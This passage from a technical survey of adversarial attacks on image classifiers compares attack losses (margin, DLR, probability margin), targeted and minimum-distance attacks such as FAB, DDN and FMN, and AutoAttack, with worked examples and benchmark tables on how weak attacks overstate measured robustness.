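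A constant large enough for the attack to start changing the input is then about half a million times larger than it needs to be near the boundary, so the attack ignores distance there when it should be balancing distance against success. The average constant needed for f4 was a million.

They apply this argument to f1 and f4. It also works for f2 and f3, which depend on differences between probabilities too, but not for the target's cross-entropy loss, −ln pₜ. The slope of that loss with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − pₜ), which is close to −1 at the start, when pₜ is close to zero. On a confident network, the loss therefore has almost the same gradient at the original picture as the margin does, which would explain why f5 did so well.

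For their final attack, Carlini and Wagner chose a variant of f6:

max(zₒ − zₜ, −κ)

With κ = 0, the attack only has to reach the target class. A larger κ makes it continue until the target class leads by κ. The attack succeeded on every picture against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### Shifting and rescaling the logits

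For the rest of this section, the allowed set is fixed and the attacker maximises the objective. Shifting or rescaling all the logits together does not change any prediction, so ideally it would not change the attack either.

In the table, y is the true class, w is the wrong class with the highest logit, and t is a chosen wrong class. The logits z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest overall.

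| Objective | Formula | Does the sign settle the prediction? | Effect of multiplying all logits by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | No, it is never negative | Value and gradient direction change |
| Margin | z_w − z_y | Yes | Value is multiplied by a |
| Probability margin | p_w − p_y | Yes | Value and gradient direction change |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | (z_w − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎) | Yes | None |
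| Single target | z_t − z_y | Only if positive | Value is multiplied by a |

A shift, which adds the same number to every logit, affects none of these objectives, even if the number varies with the input. It does affect an attack that follows the gradient of a single logit, as Margin Decomposition does in its first stage, because the gradient of the added number could send such an attack in any direction.

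Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that scale would not matter. While the prediction is right, DLR lies between −1 and 0. Its denominator also favours outputs with a single close rival. Take three classes with class 1 as the true one:

| Logits | Margin | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 0) | −1 | 0.35 | −0.33 |
| (3, 2, 1.9) | −1 | 0.53 | −0.91 |

The margin loss is the same for both outputs. Cross-entropy is higher for the output where two wrong classes score close to the true class, and DLR is higher for the output where only one does. The attacker needs only one wrong class to score above the true class, so DLR's bias is more useful.

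DLR also copes with a network whose logits shrink as the input moves away from the original. If they go from (10, 5, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0), the margin loss rises from −5 to −0.5 and looks like progress. DLR stays at −0.5. (The formula needs a third logit, so it can't help with two-class problems like the ballot bubbles.)

Croce and Hein ran each loss on the 43 networks from their L-infinity comparison. These are the average robust accuracies, where the middle column is the most reliable fixed-step version of PGD:

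| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Much of cross-entropy's deficit comes from networks with gradient masking. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 0.49% with DLR. That network accounts for about 2 of the 5.5 points between the two averages. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was the stronger of the two, reducing accuracy to 44.75%, compared with 46.03% for DLR.

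The case for DLR over the margin loss also depends on the networks where their results differ most. The two losses perform similarly on average, but DLR was up to 21 points better on a single network and never more than 5 points worse.

### One wrong class at a time

An attack that maximizes the margin loss follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, even if that logit can't exceed the true class's anywhere in the allowed set. MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues, avoids this by maximizing z_t − z_y, the logit of one fixed wrong class t minus that of the true class y, then restarting with another wrong class.

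They motivate it with a one-dimensional example. Suppose the input x can move between −1 and 1 from a starting value of 0, class 0 is the true class, and the logit differences are

z₁ − z₀ = 0.6x − 0.8

z₂ − z₀ = −x − 0.8

The margin loss is the higher of these two lines, a V with its lowest point at 0. I chose the numbers, but the shape comes from the paper. If PGD starts to the right of 0, it climbs to x = 1, where the margin loss is −0.2 and the prediction is correct. If it starts to the left, it climbs to x = −1, where the margin loss is 0.2 and the prediction is class 2. At least one of two random starts therefore succeeds 75% of the time, while running PGD once for each wrong class always succeeds. In a more lopsided version of the example, two random starts succeed only 25% of the time.

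Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When a misclassified input was within reach, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, and MultiTargeted found one every time. PGD never failed when both wrong classes were predicted somewhere in the allowed set, but it succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one was. These figures imply that about half the vulnerable inputs had a single reachable wrong class. Good classifiers should have few reachable wrong classes, so this weakness of PGD probably matters most for the networks that are hardest to attack.

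For a linear classifier, running the attack once per wrong class provably finds the maximum of the margin loss if the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With C classes, each of the C − 1 logit differences is a linear function, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its global one. Each run can therefore find the maximum of one difference, and the highest of these C − 1 maxima is the maximum of the margin loss.

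As worded, the theorem also covers cross-entropy, but it is false for that loss. In the toy disc of radius 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), and no single-target run ends there. Missing that point does not hurt the attacker, because the classifier predicts the correct class there.

The proof needs the classifier to be linear only within the allowed set. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks come fairly close to this, while the digit network of Mądry and colleagues doesn't. The results fit. This table compares accuracy under MultiTargeted with accuracy under a carefully tuned PGD that computed the same number of gradients:

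| Network | ε | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

On digits, random starts helped more than separate targets. The gains on CIFAR-10 are small, but they can affect comparisons between networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed in robustness under ordinary PGD were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

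Croce and Hein also made a targeted version of DLR. Replacing only z_w with z_t would fail when the prediction is right and the target has the third-highest logit, because the loss would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. They therefore also replaced z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. With nine target classes tried in turn, targeted DLR beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the untargeted attack had only five starts. On digits, the targeted version was worse for six of nine networks.

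### What BETA's proposition guarantees

Robey and colleagues propose a similar attack called BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack. It climbs z_t − z_y separately for every wrong class and keeps the altered input with the highest final value. The justification is a proposition about the highest value that any of these differences reaches anywhere in the allowed set:

- If this value is positive, the input that attains it is misclassified.
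- If it is zero or negative, the allowed set contains no misclassified input (counting ties as correct).

This holds for any classifier, and it follows almost directly from the definition of a prediction.

Robey and colleagues compare the proposition with the theorem by Gowal and colleagues, which they note covers only linear functions. The theorem guarantees that a search will find the maximum, while the proposition only establishes what the maximum would mean if a search found it. In a deep network, each logit difference can have many local maxima, and gradient ascent may stop at any of them, so a misclassified input may exist even if BETA finds none.

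In practice, BETA roughly ties with targeted Auto-PGD. Robey and colleagues ran both on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, with 30 steps and a single restart. The most robust network kept 70.78% accuracy under BETA and 70.75% under targeted Auto-PGD. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's package of four attacks, reduced this to 70.69% but used much more computation. BETA did not beat targeted Auto-PGD on any of the nine networks, but it was never more than 0.13 percentage points weaker. BETA's main attraction is its simplicity, since it uses a standard optimiser and needs no special rules for the step size.

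### Changing the objective during a run

Targeting every wrong class takes a lot of compute when there are a thousand of them. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) proposes a method that takes less. It splits one PGD run into equal stages and increases a different loss in each, starting each stage where the last one ended.

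They tested this on 25 adversarially robust networks, with 100 steps and no restarts. Here are four of the networks:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy, then margin | Margin, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.29% | 52.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.45% | 51.86% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 33.17% | 30.84% | 32.34% | 29.43% | 30.83% |
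| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 38.78% | 37.62% | 38.04% | 35.30% | 37.64% |

The margin loss was the best single loss, or tied for best, on 23 of the 25 networks. DLR was weaker than the margin on all 25, so its scale invariance brought no visible benefit here. Starting with cross-entropy and switching to the margin beat either loss alone on every network. The average gain over the better of the two was about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 points on ImageNet. Switching from the margin to DLR made almost no difference.

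Cross-entropy need not hurt the attack, even though its maximum can be at a correctly classified input, because it only chooses the starting point for the final stage, which raises the margin. Antoniou and colleagues found that switching losses made the search visit more distant points and mattered more than choosing step sizes carefully. Alternating all three losses with a fixed step size beat untargeted Auto-PGD with either cross-entropy or DLR on all 15 CIFAR-10 networks.

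### The return of the probability margin

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, went back to the difference between probabilities, p_w − p_y, which is essentially Carlini and Wagner's f2 in untargeted form. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two others:

p_y · (gradient of −ln p_y) + p_w · (gradient of ln p_w)

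The first part lowers the true class's probability, as the usual cross-entropy attack does. The second raises the leading wrong class's probability.

The table shows how much of this mixture's upward push goes to wrong classes other than the leading rival. It uses three classes, with the true class first and the leading rival second, and gives the third class's share of the total weight on the wrong-class logits.

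| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Probability margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.12, 0.08) | 40% | 21% | 0% |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The probability margin pushes up several wrong classes when the input is far from the boundary, somewhat like cross-entropy, but at the boundary it pushes in exactly the same direction as the logit margin. This change is gradual, whereas Antoniou and colleagues make it with a sudden switch.

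Xie and colleagues compared the losses on 29 leading robust networks, using 100 steps of PGD. The averages below come from their results for the individual networks and include AutoAttack for comparison.

| Data | Networks | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.3% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 37.7% | 36.8% |
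| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 53.5% |

The probability margin beat the other three losses on all 29 networks. Its average lead over the best of them was about 0.25 points with ten classes, 0.5 with a hundred and 1.3 with a thousand.

Cross-entropy came closest to the margin on ImageNet, which doesn't fit the idea that cross-entropy does worse as the number of classes grows. It beat the margin on three of the 11 ImageNet networks and DLR on eight. One possible reason is that the margin uses only one of the 999 other classes at a time, and often the wrong one. The ImageNet networks also have different architectures and a smaller ε (4/255 instead of 8/255), so the number of classes isn't the only difference between rows.

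The main reason probability margins failed in 2016 but succeeded in 2024 is probably that the two attacks use the gradient differently. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimizes the objective together with a distance term, which outweighs the objective when the objective's gradient is tiny. PGD under an L-infinity limit uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of one millionth changes the image as much as an entry of one half.

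Carlini and Wagner also attacked ordinary networks, while Xie and colleagues attacked adversarially trained ones. With two classes, the slope of the probability margin with respect to the logit margin is 2p(1 − p), where p is the true class's probability. The slope is 0.5 at the decision boundary. At a logit margin of 14.4, the median that *ADS-C* reports for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it is about 450,000 times smaller than at the boundary. At a margin of 2, which is more typical of an adversarially trained network, it is 0.21. I expect the probability margin to fail again on a network with enormous logits, because its gradient would round to zero just as the cross-entropy gradient does.

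A better loss helps less when the search is also better. Xie and colleagues also used the probability margin in the two-stage procedure of Margin Decomposition. On ImageNet, this beat the original logit version by about 0.3 points on average, compared with the 1.3-point lead under plain PGD. Alternating between losses, in the style of Antoniou and colleagues, beat using the probability margin alone on 28 of the 29 networks.

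### Which property matters when

On a network with very large logits, the logit margin and DLR both avoid the vanishing gradient, and DLR is the safer choice if the scale of the logits might vary between inputs. These advantages hardly matter on adversarially trained networks with moderate logits, where larger gains have come from trying several wrong classes, either by targeting them one by one or by using a loss that gives them all some weight early in the attack.

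An attack objective can work well even if its sign doesn't always match the prediction. Xie and colleagues replaced the probability margin with β · p_w − p_y, whose sign can disagree with the prediction for any β other than 1. With β = 0.75, the output (0.42, 0.48, 0.10) has a value of −0.06 when the first class is correct, even though the prediction is wrong. Yet on all six networks they tried, PGD with β = 0.75 did as well as with β = 1, or up to 0.13 points better. An attacker can check the prediction directly, so the objective only has to lead the search to a region that contains misclassified inputs.

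Where the objective peaks matters more as the search improves, so extra computation helps most when the objective's sign determines whether the input is misclassified.

Cross-entropy is still the better choice against classifiers that add randomness to their outputs. An input just past the boundary may get the right label on the next run, so the attacker gains by pushing the true class's probability down further. In Croce and Hein's nine evaluations of randomised CIFAR-10 defences, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy beat Auto-PGD with DLR every time, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

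## Can an attack look for the boundary instead of climbing a loss?

A fixed-budget attack searches inside an allowed set and can end at a point where the loss is high but the prediction is still correct. A minimum-distance attack has no such set and looks for the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong. It returns only misclassified points.

An attack that looks for the boundary can still fail to find an error, or find one that isn't the nearest. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the nearest error exactly is impractical for large networks. The distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error.

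Such an attack needs only one run to cover every ε. An evaluator records the distance found for each picture, and the measured robust accuracy at any ε is the share of pictures whose distance is larger than ε.

### Treating the boundary as flat

For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with each wrong class has an exact formula. It is the true class's lead over that class, divided by the length of the gradient of the lead. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*, applies this formula to a network as if it were linear near the current point:

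1. For every wrong class, compute the true class's lead and the gradient of that lead.
2. Divide the lead by the gradient's length to estimate the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Step straight to the boundary with the smallest estimate.
4. If the prediction hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02, because the search often ends exactly on the boundary.

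In the toy classifier with logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), the true class's logit at the input (0, −1) is 1 higher than each of the others. The gradients of both logit differences have length 1.414, so both boundaries are 0.707 away. If DeepFool picks class 3, it steps to (0.5, −0.5), where classes 1 and 3 tie. The final 2% overshoot takes it to (0.51, −0.49), where the prediction is class 3. Following the cross-entropy gradient straight up would take a step of 1 to reach the boundary at (0, 0). DeepFool's step is shorter because it compares the other classes one at a time instead of averaging their directions.

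On real networks, DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that, for one CIFAR-10 network, its changes averaged 2.3% of the picture's L2 length and took 1.1 seconds per picture to find. The older optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues took over 50 seconds per picture, and its changes averaged 2.4%.

However, DeepFool stops at the first error it finds, which need not be the nearest. Suppose there are two classes, the margin loss is x₁ + 2x₂² − 1, and the original input is (0, 0). The gradient at the original points along x₁, so DeepFool goes to (1, 0), a distance of 1. But the boundary curves around the original, and its nearest points are (0.25, 0.61) and (0.25, −0.61), at a distance of 0.66. DeepFool can also step far beyond the boundary where the logits are nearly flat, because the estimated distance there is very large.

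These errors can be large in practice. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, tested DeepFool on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. At an L2 limit of 0.5, DeepFool's distances implied a robust accuracy of 38.3%, while their own attack gave 0.1%.

### Pulling the search back towards the original

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, uses the logits and their gradients, as DeepFool does, but continues after the first misclassification. At each step, it makes a flat estimate of the boundary and finds the points on it nearest to the current point and to the original image. It then moves to a weighted average of these two points, overshooting slightly. In Croce and Hein's small-image tests, the second point's weight was at most 0.1. Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB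 moves it a tenth of the way back to the original before continuing. At the end, it searches the line between the original and the closest misclassified point it found for an even closer one.

FAB can also restart from random points, which helps in the curved example. When it starts from (0, 0), every gradient along its path points along x₁, so it never leaves that axis and ends about 1 away from (0, 0). A restart from (0.3, 0.4) reaches a misclassified point 0.71 away from (0, 0) in one step.

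Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect FAB, since the lead and its gradient scale by the same factor. On one CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits, FAB measured a robust accuracy of 0.3%. PGD with cross-entropy measured 90.2%, which fell to 2.5% with rescaled logits and a larger step size. Croce and Hein describe FAB as robust to gradient masking. That is fair for masking caused by large logits, but FAB still relies on the gradient's direction, so it isn't robust to a gradient that points the wrong way.

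### Letting the prediction set the radius

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses a constant c to balance distance against misclassification. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for handwritten digits ranged from 1/2,048 to 32 depending on the picture, so the attack spends most of its time searching for it. Their alternative, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no such constant. It steps along the cross-entropy gradient, then rescales the total change to a chosen L2 length. The next length is 5% shorter if the current point is misclassified and 5% longer otherwise.

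| Data | Attack | Success | Median L2 change | Gradients computed per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.41 | 54,007 |
| | DeepFool | 75.4% | 2.29 | 98 |
| | DDN | 100% | 1.45 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.145 | 36,009 |
| | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.150 | 25 |
| | DDN | 100% | 0.133 | 100 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.398 | 21,309 |
| | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.266 | 41 |
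| | DDN | 99.6% | 0.323 | 100 |

These networks had no adversarial training, and the medians count each failed attack as a very large change. DDN nearly matches or beats the Carlini–Wagner attack while computing a few hundred times fewer gradients. DeepFool has the best median on ImageNet, so its weakness is its reliability more than the quality of its typical result.

DDN uses the prediction to set the length of its perturbation but still takes the direction from cross-entropy. In the toy classifier, that direction is straight up. The perturbation grows until the point passes (0, 0), and the point then moves back and forth across the boundary there. The smallest change DDN returns has length just over 1, although the nearest boundary is 0.707 away. Starting slightly to one side wouldn't reliably help, because the search drifts back to the centre line. So following cross-entropy can lead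 an attack to return a larger change than necessary, even when every point it returns is misclassified.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) presents the FMN attack, which replaces cross-entropy with the margin loss. In the toy case, FMN follows one rival at a time, and its first estimate of the distance to the boundary, the lead divided by the gradient length, is exactly 0.707. FMN uses such estimates to set the allowed radius until it finds an error. After that, it shrinks the radius when the current point is misclassified and grows it otherwise, in smaller and smaller steps. DDN forces every change to have exactly the chosen length, whereas FMN only shortens changes that exceed the radius, so FMN also works for other distances, including L-infinity.

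Pintor and colleagues say FMN converges to a local optimum, a boundary point where the loss gradient and the distance gradient point in opposite directions. A point can meet this condition without being the closest boundary point to the original input, even within its own neighbourhood. In the curved example, FMN starts from (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0), which meets the condition although every other nearby boundary point is closer to the original input. FMN also needs more tuning than its first description suggests, and a later paper, *HO-FMN* (2024), is devoted to tuning its settings.

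### Following the boundary with labels alone

Some attackers see only the predicted class. They can start with a picture that the classifier puts in a different class from the original, such as a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two such methods. Boundary Attack moves along the decision boundary towards the original, staying on the side where the picture is misclassified. HopSkipJump also estimates which way the boundary faces, and uses binary search to return to it.

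To make that estimate, an attacker tries many small random changes to a point on the boundary and scores each one +1 if the result is misclassified and −1 if it isn't. Averaging the changes, each multiplied by its score, gives a vector that points roughly across the boundary. In high dimensions, a good estimate takes many random changes. For a flat boundary and an input of 3,072 numbers, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.14 after 100 changes and 0.82 after 10,000. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the random changes in the latent space of an image generator instead of directly in the pixels.

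Vanishing gradients can't stop these attacks, but starting in the wrong region can keep them from finding the nearest boundary. Move the toy input to (0.2, −1), so that the boundary with class 3 is 0.57 away and the boundary with class 2 is 0.85 away. An attack that starts in class 2 and only accepts moves towards the input ends at (−0.4, −0.4), on the farther boundary. To reach class 3 without passing through correctly classified points, it would have to go over the tip at (0, 0), which is 1.02 from the input. FMN has the same problem if an evaluator starts it from a misclassified picture.

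### Stopping at the first error, then bisecting

Le and colleagues propose a simpler search that uses logits and gradients. For each of the 3 to 10 highest-scoring wrong classes, it takes up to 16 steps of size ε/4 to increase that class's logit minus the true class's, without projecting back into an allowed set. When a step crosses the boundary, the search repeatedly halves the interval between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one. It returns the closest misclassified point found for any class.

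For the toy input with ε = 0.8 and L-infinity distance, the path towards class 3 goes through (0.2, −0.8) and (0.4, −0.6) to (0.6, −0.4), which is misclassified. The first bisection gives (0.5, −0.5), the exact answer. On a curved boundary, the result can be farther from the input than necessary, because the search doesn't move along the boundary to find a closer point.

The search was tested under two limits on how much the pictures can change. The ordinary limit allows each picture an L-infinity change of up to 8/255. The average limit caps the root-mean-square change over the whole test set at 8/255, so an attacker can change easily misclassified pictures less and others more. The table shows accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network.

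| Attack | Ordinary limit | Average limit | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and bisect | 58.54% | 25.19% | 4 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 56.01% | 32.74% | 2 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 57.58% | 40.59% | 5 |
| AutoAttack | 55.54% | 34.96% | 104 |

Under the average limit, search and bisect gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all 18 networks tested. Short changes help more under this limit because any unnecessary distance uses up the shared budget. The other attacks were also given a bisection step, and did considerably worse without it. Under the ordinary limit, search and bisect was weaker than AutoAttack on all three networks where both were run. One likely reason is that the search can leave the allowed set after only four steps, while PGD keeps exploring inside it.

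### Cost and reliability against fixed-budget attacks

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using the same number of restarts. The results are robust accuracies averaged over several networks and five values of ε per network. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Data | Distance | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 46.07% | 45.47% |
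| Digits and CIFAR-10 | L2 | 44.94% | 35.57% |
| Restricted ImageNet | L-infinity | 26.91% | 27.83% |
| Restricted ImageNet | L2 | 31.75% | 33.24% |

Neither attack was reliable on its own. In its worst L2 case on the smaller images, PGD was 64.8 points behind the best attack, and FAB was 17.1 points behind in its worst L-infinity case.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover the five values of ε, while FAB took 12,093. For a single ε, PGD would have needed about half as long as FAB. FAB also slows down when there are many classes, because each step needs a gradient for every class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein suggest a version that targets one likely class at a time and counts any misclassification as a success.

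The newest minimum-distance attacks build on fixed-budget ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) adapt Auto-PGD by changing the allowed radius during the run, much as FMN does. When the new version halves its step size, it returns to the closest misclassified point rather than the point with the highest loss.

Scionis and colleagues combined this attack with FMN, DDN's relatives and others, keeping the shortest change any of them found for each picture. They compared the combination with AutoAttack on 13 networks they hadn't used to choose the attacks in it. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per picture, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard L2 limit on all 13, by 1.5 points on average. Under L-infinity it did so on only 5, and was 0.2 points weaker on average. AutoAttack never needed more than about 7,000 passes on these networks,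 but those passes give a result for only one ε. All the combined attacks use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the combination can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients.

### The smallest change or the most confident error

Suppose an input can move along a line. The margin loss rises just above zero half a unit to the left. It becomes positive 0.7 units to the right and reaches 3 at a distance of 1. A minimum-distance attack should go left, while an attack that maximises the margin loss within a limit of 1 should go right, where the classifier is much more confident in its wrong answer. If the limit is 0.6, the only errors within reach are on the left.

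An evaluator needs the smallest change that causes an error to measure how far a picture is from misclassification, or to compare networks over a range of limits, since their ranking can depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 of them moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. For robust accuracy at one fixed ε, any error within the limit is enough, and a fixed-budget attack often takes less computation.

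The smallest change that causes an error leaves the wrong class barely ahead, so even rounding the pixels to whole colour levels can restore the right prediction. Rony and colleagues round at every step so that the errors they count still occur when the image is saved to a file. A larger change makes sense when testing whether an error survives compression or also occurs on another network, and Carlini and Wagner's setting κ allows the attack to push the wrong class further ahead for this purpose.

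## How much does the gap inflate measured robustness, and how do evaluators guard against it?

An attack that fails to find a misclassified input that exists makes a classifier look more robust than it is. For networks with standard adversarial training, the overestimate is usually a few percentage points. For many other defences it was tens of points, and several that seemed robust had almost no robustness.

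### Four attacks on 49 networks

Much of the evidence comes from AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that Croce and Hein built in 2020 and ran on over 50 networks from 35 papers. They fixed its settings in advance so that nobody would have to tune it for a new defence:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss takes 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
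- FAB, the minimum-distance attack, also aims at nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that help. It uses the network's output scores but no gradients, and it may query the network 5,000 times.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining them helps because each attack does badly on some network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind the best of the four, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59, while targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 behind. The attacks also succeed on different images. On one network, accuracy was 29.73% under targeted Auto-PGD and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under all four attacks combined.

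Of the networks tested, 49 were deterministic, meaning that they always give the same output for the same picture. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The exception was 0.03 points higher, and its original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. The median drop was 3.9 points. Thirteen networks lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30, including a digit classifier that fell from 64.25% to zero. (Some papers had tested only a subset of the pictures, so very small differences mean little.)

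### How much of the drop came from the objective?

Croce and Hein ran several other attacks on the same networks, so we can break the drops into parts. The table averages their results for the 25 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at ε = 8/255, separating those that lost less than 10 points under AutoAttack from those that lost more.

| Source of the robust accuracy | 16 networks with smaller drops | 9 networks with larger drops |
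|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, fixed step | 49.5% | 53.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 49.2% | 51.0% |
| Auto-PGD, margin loss | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 46.6% | 24.4% |
| AutoAttack | 46.5% | 23.1% |

The original papers reported the same average robustness for both groups, so their figures gave no hint of which defences would fail.

Across the 16 networks, a better step-size rule lowered the average by 0.3 points, and replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered it by another 0.2. Targeting the wrong classes one by one lowered it by 2.4, though this also took more computation. On these networks, trying several wrong classes mattered more than the choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss.

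The objective, the search and gradient masking all contribute to the larger drops, but their effects can't be separated with these data. One network accounts for 9.5 points of the 13.4-point difference between cross-entropy and the margin loss, and its gradients under cross-entropy were masked. Nearly all the further gain from targeting comes from five networks trained with methods that produce imbalanced gradients, which steer the search in the wrong direction.

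On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD left accuracy at about 89.4% whether it used cross-entropy or the margin loss. Switching to Square Attack, which uses a different search method, lowered accuracy to 88.56%. Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all nine digit networks.

The other case is k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest outputs of each layer, which makes the network's output change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. FAB didn't cause a single misclassification. Targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 32.34%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, a clear sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack's combined figure of 18.50% still greatly overstated the defence's robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

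### Keep every success

An attack can also find a misclassified input and then move on to one that is classified correctly, as in this invented run on a three-class classifier where the first class is the true one.

| Step | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.511 | −0.88 | right |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.12 | 0.734 | −0.18 | right |
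| 2 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.06 | 0.821 | 0.13 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.21 | 0.892 | −0.08 | right |
| 4 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.968 | −0.20 | right |

The loss rises at every step. The attack succeeds at step 2 but then moves towards a point where the two wrong classes share the probability, and the true class leads again. Step 4 is both the last point and the point with the highest loss, so an evaluator who keeps either one will record this image as robust.

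Evaluators can fix this by checking the predicted class at every step and storing any misclassified input. This adds almost no computation, since the attack computes the logits at each step anyway. With the margin loss, it would be safe to keep the highest-loss point but not the last point, because a long step can overshoot a misclassified region under any loss.

For years, the PGD code in four popular libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last point it reached, even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reported this error in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. When they repeated the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, it affected 23% of pictures. They also found that AutoAttack returns the unaltered picture when it fails, which misleads anyone who then tests its output on a different network.

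### Six signs of a failed attack

Losing a success is one of six failures for which Pintor and colleagues wrote automatic tests.

| Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth stand-in for the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Unstable loss | At 100 random points within 0.001 of the picture, the loss differs by at least 10% on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
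| Silent success | The last point is classified correctly but an earlier one was not | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | In the last ten steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Take more steps or longer ones |
| Failed transfer | The altered picture fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself | Attack the whole defence |
| Failure without limits | The attack fails even when it may change the picture as much as it likes | Change the objective |

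They ran the tests on seven defences that earlier evaluations had overrated, using 100 images for each. The table compares robust accuracy under the original kind of attack, Auto-PGD with two losses, and an attack repaired according to the signs.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
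| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of altered pictures | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
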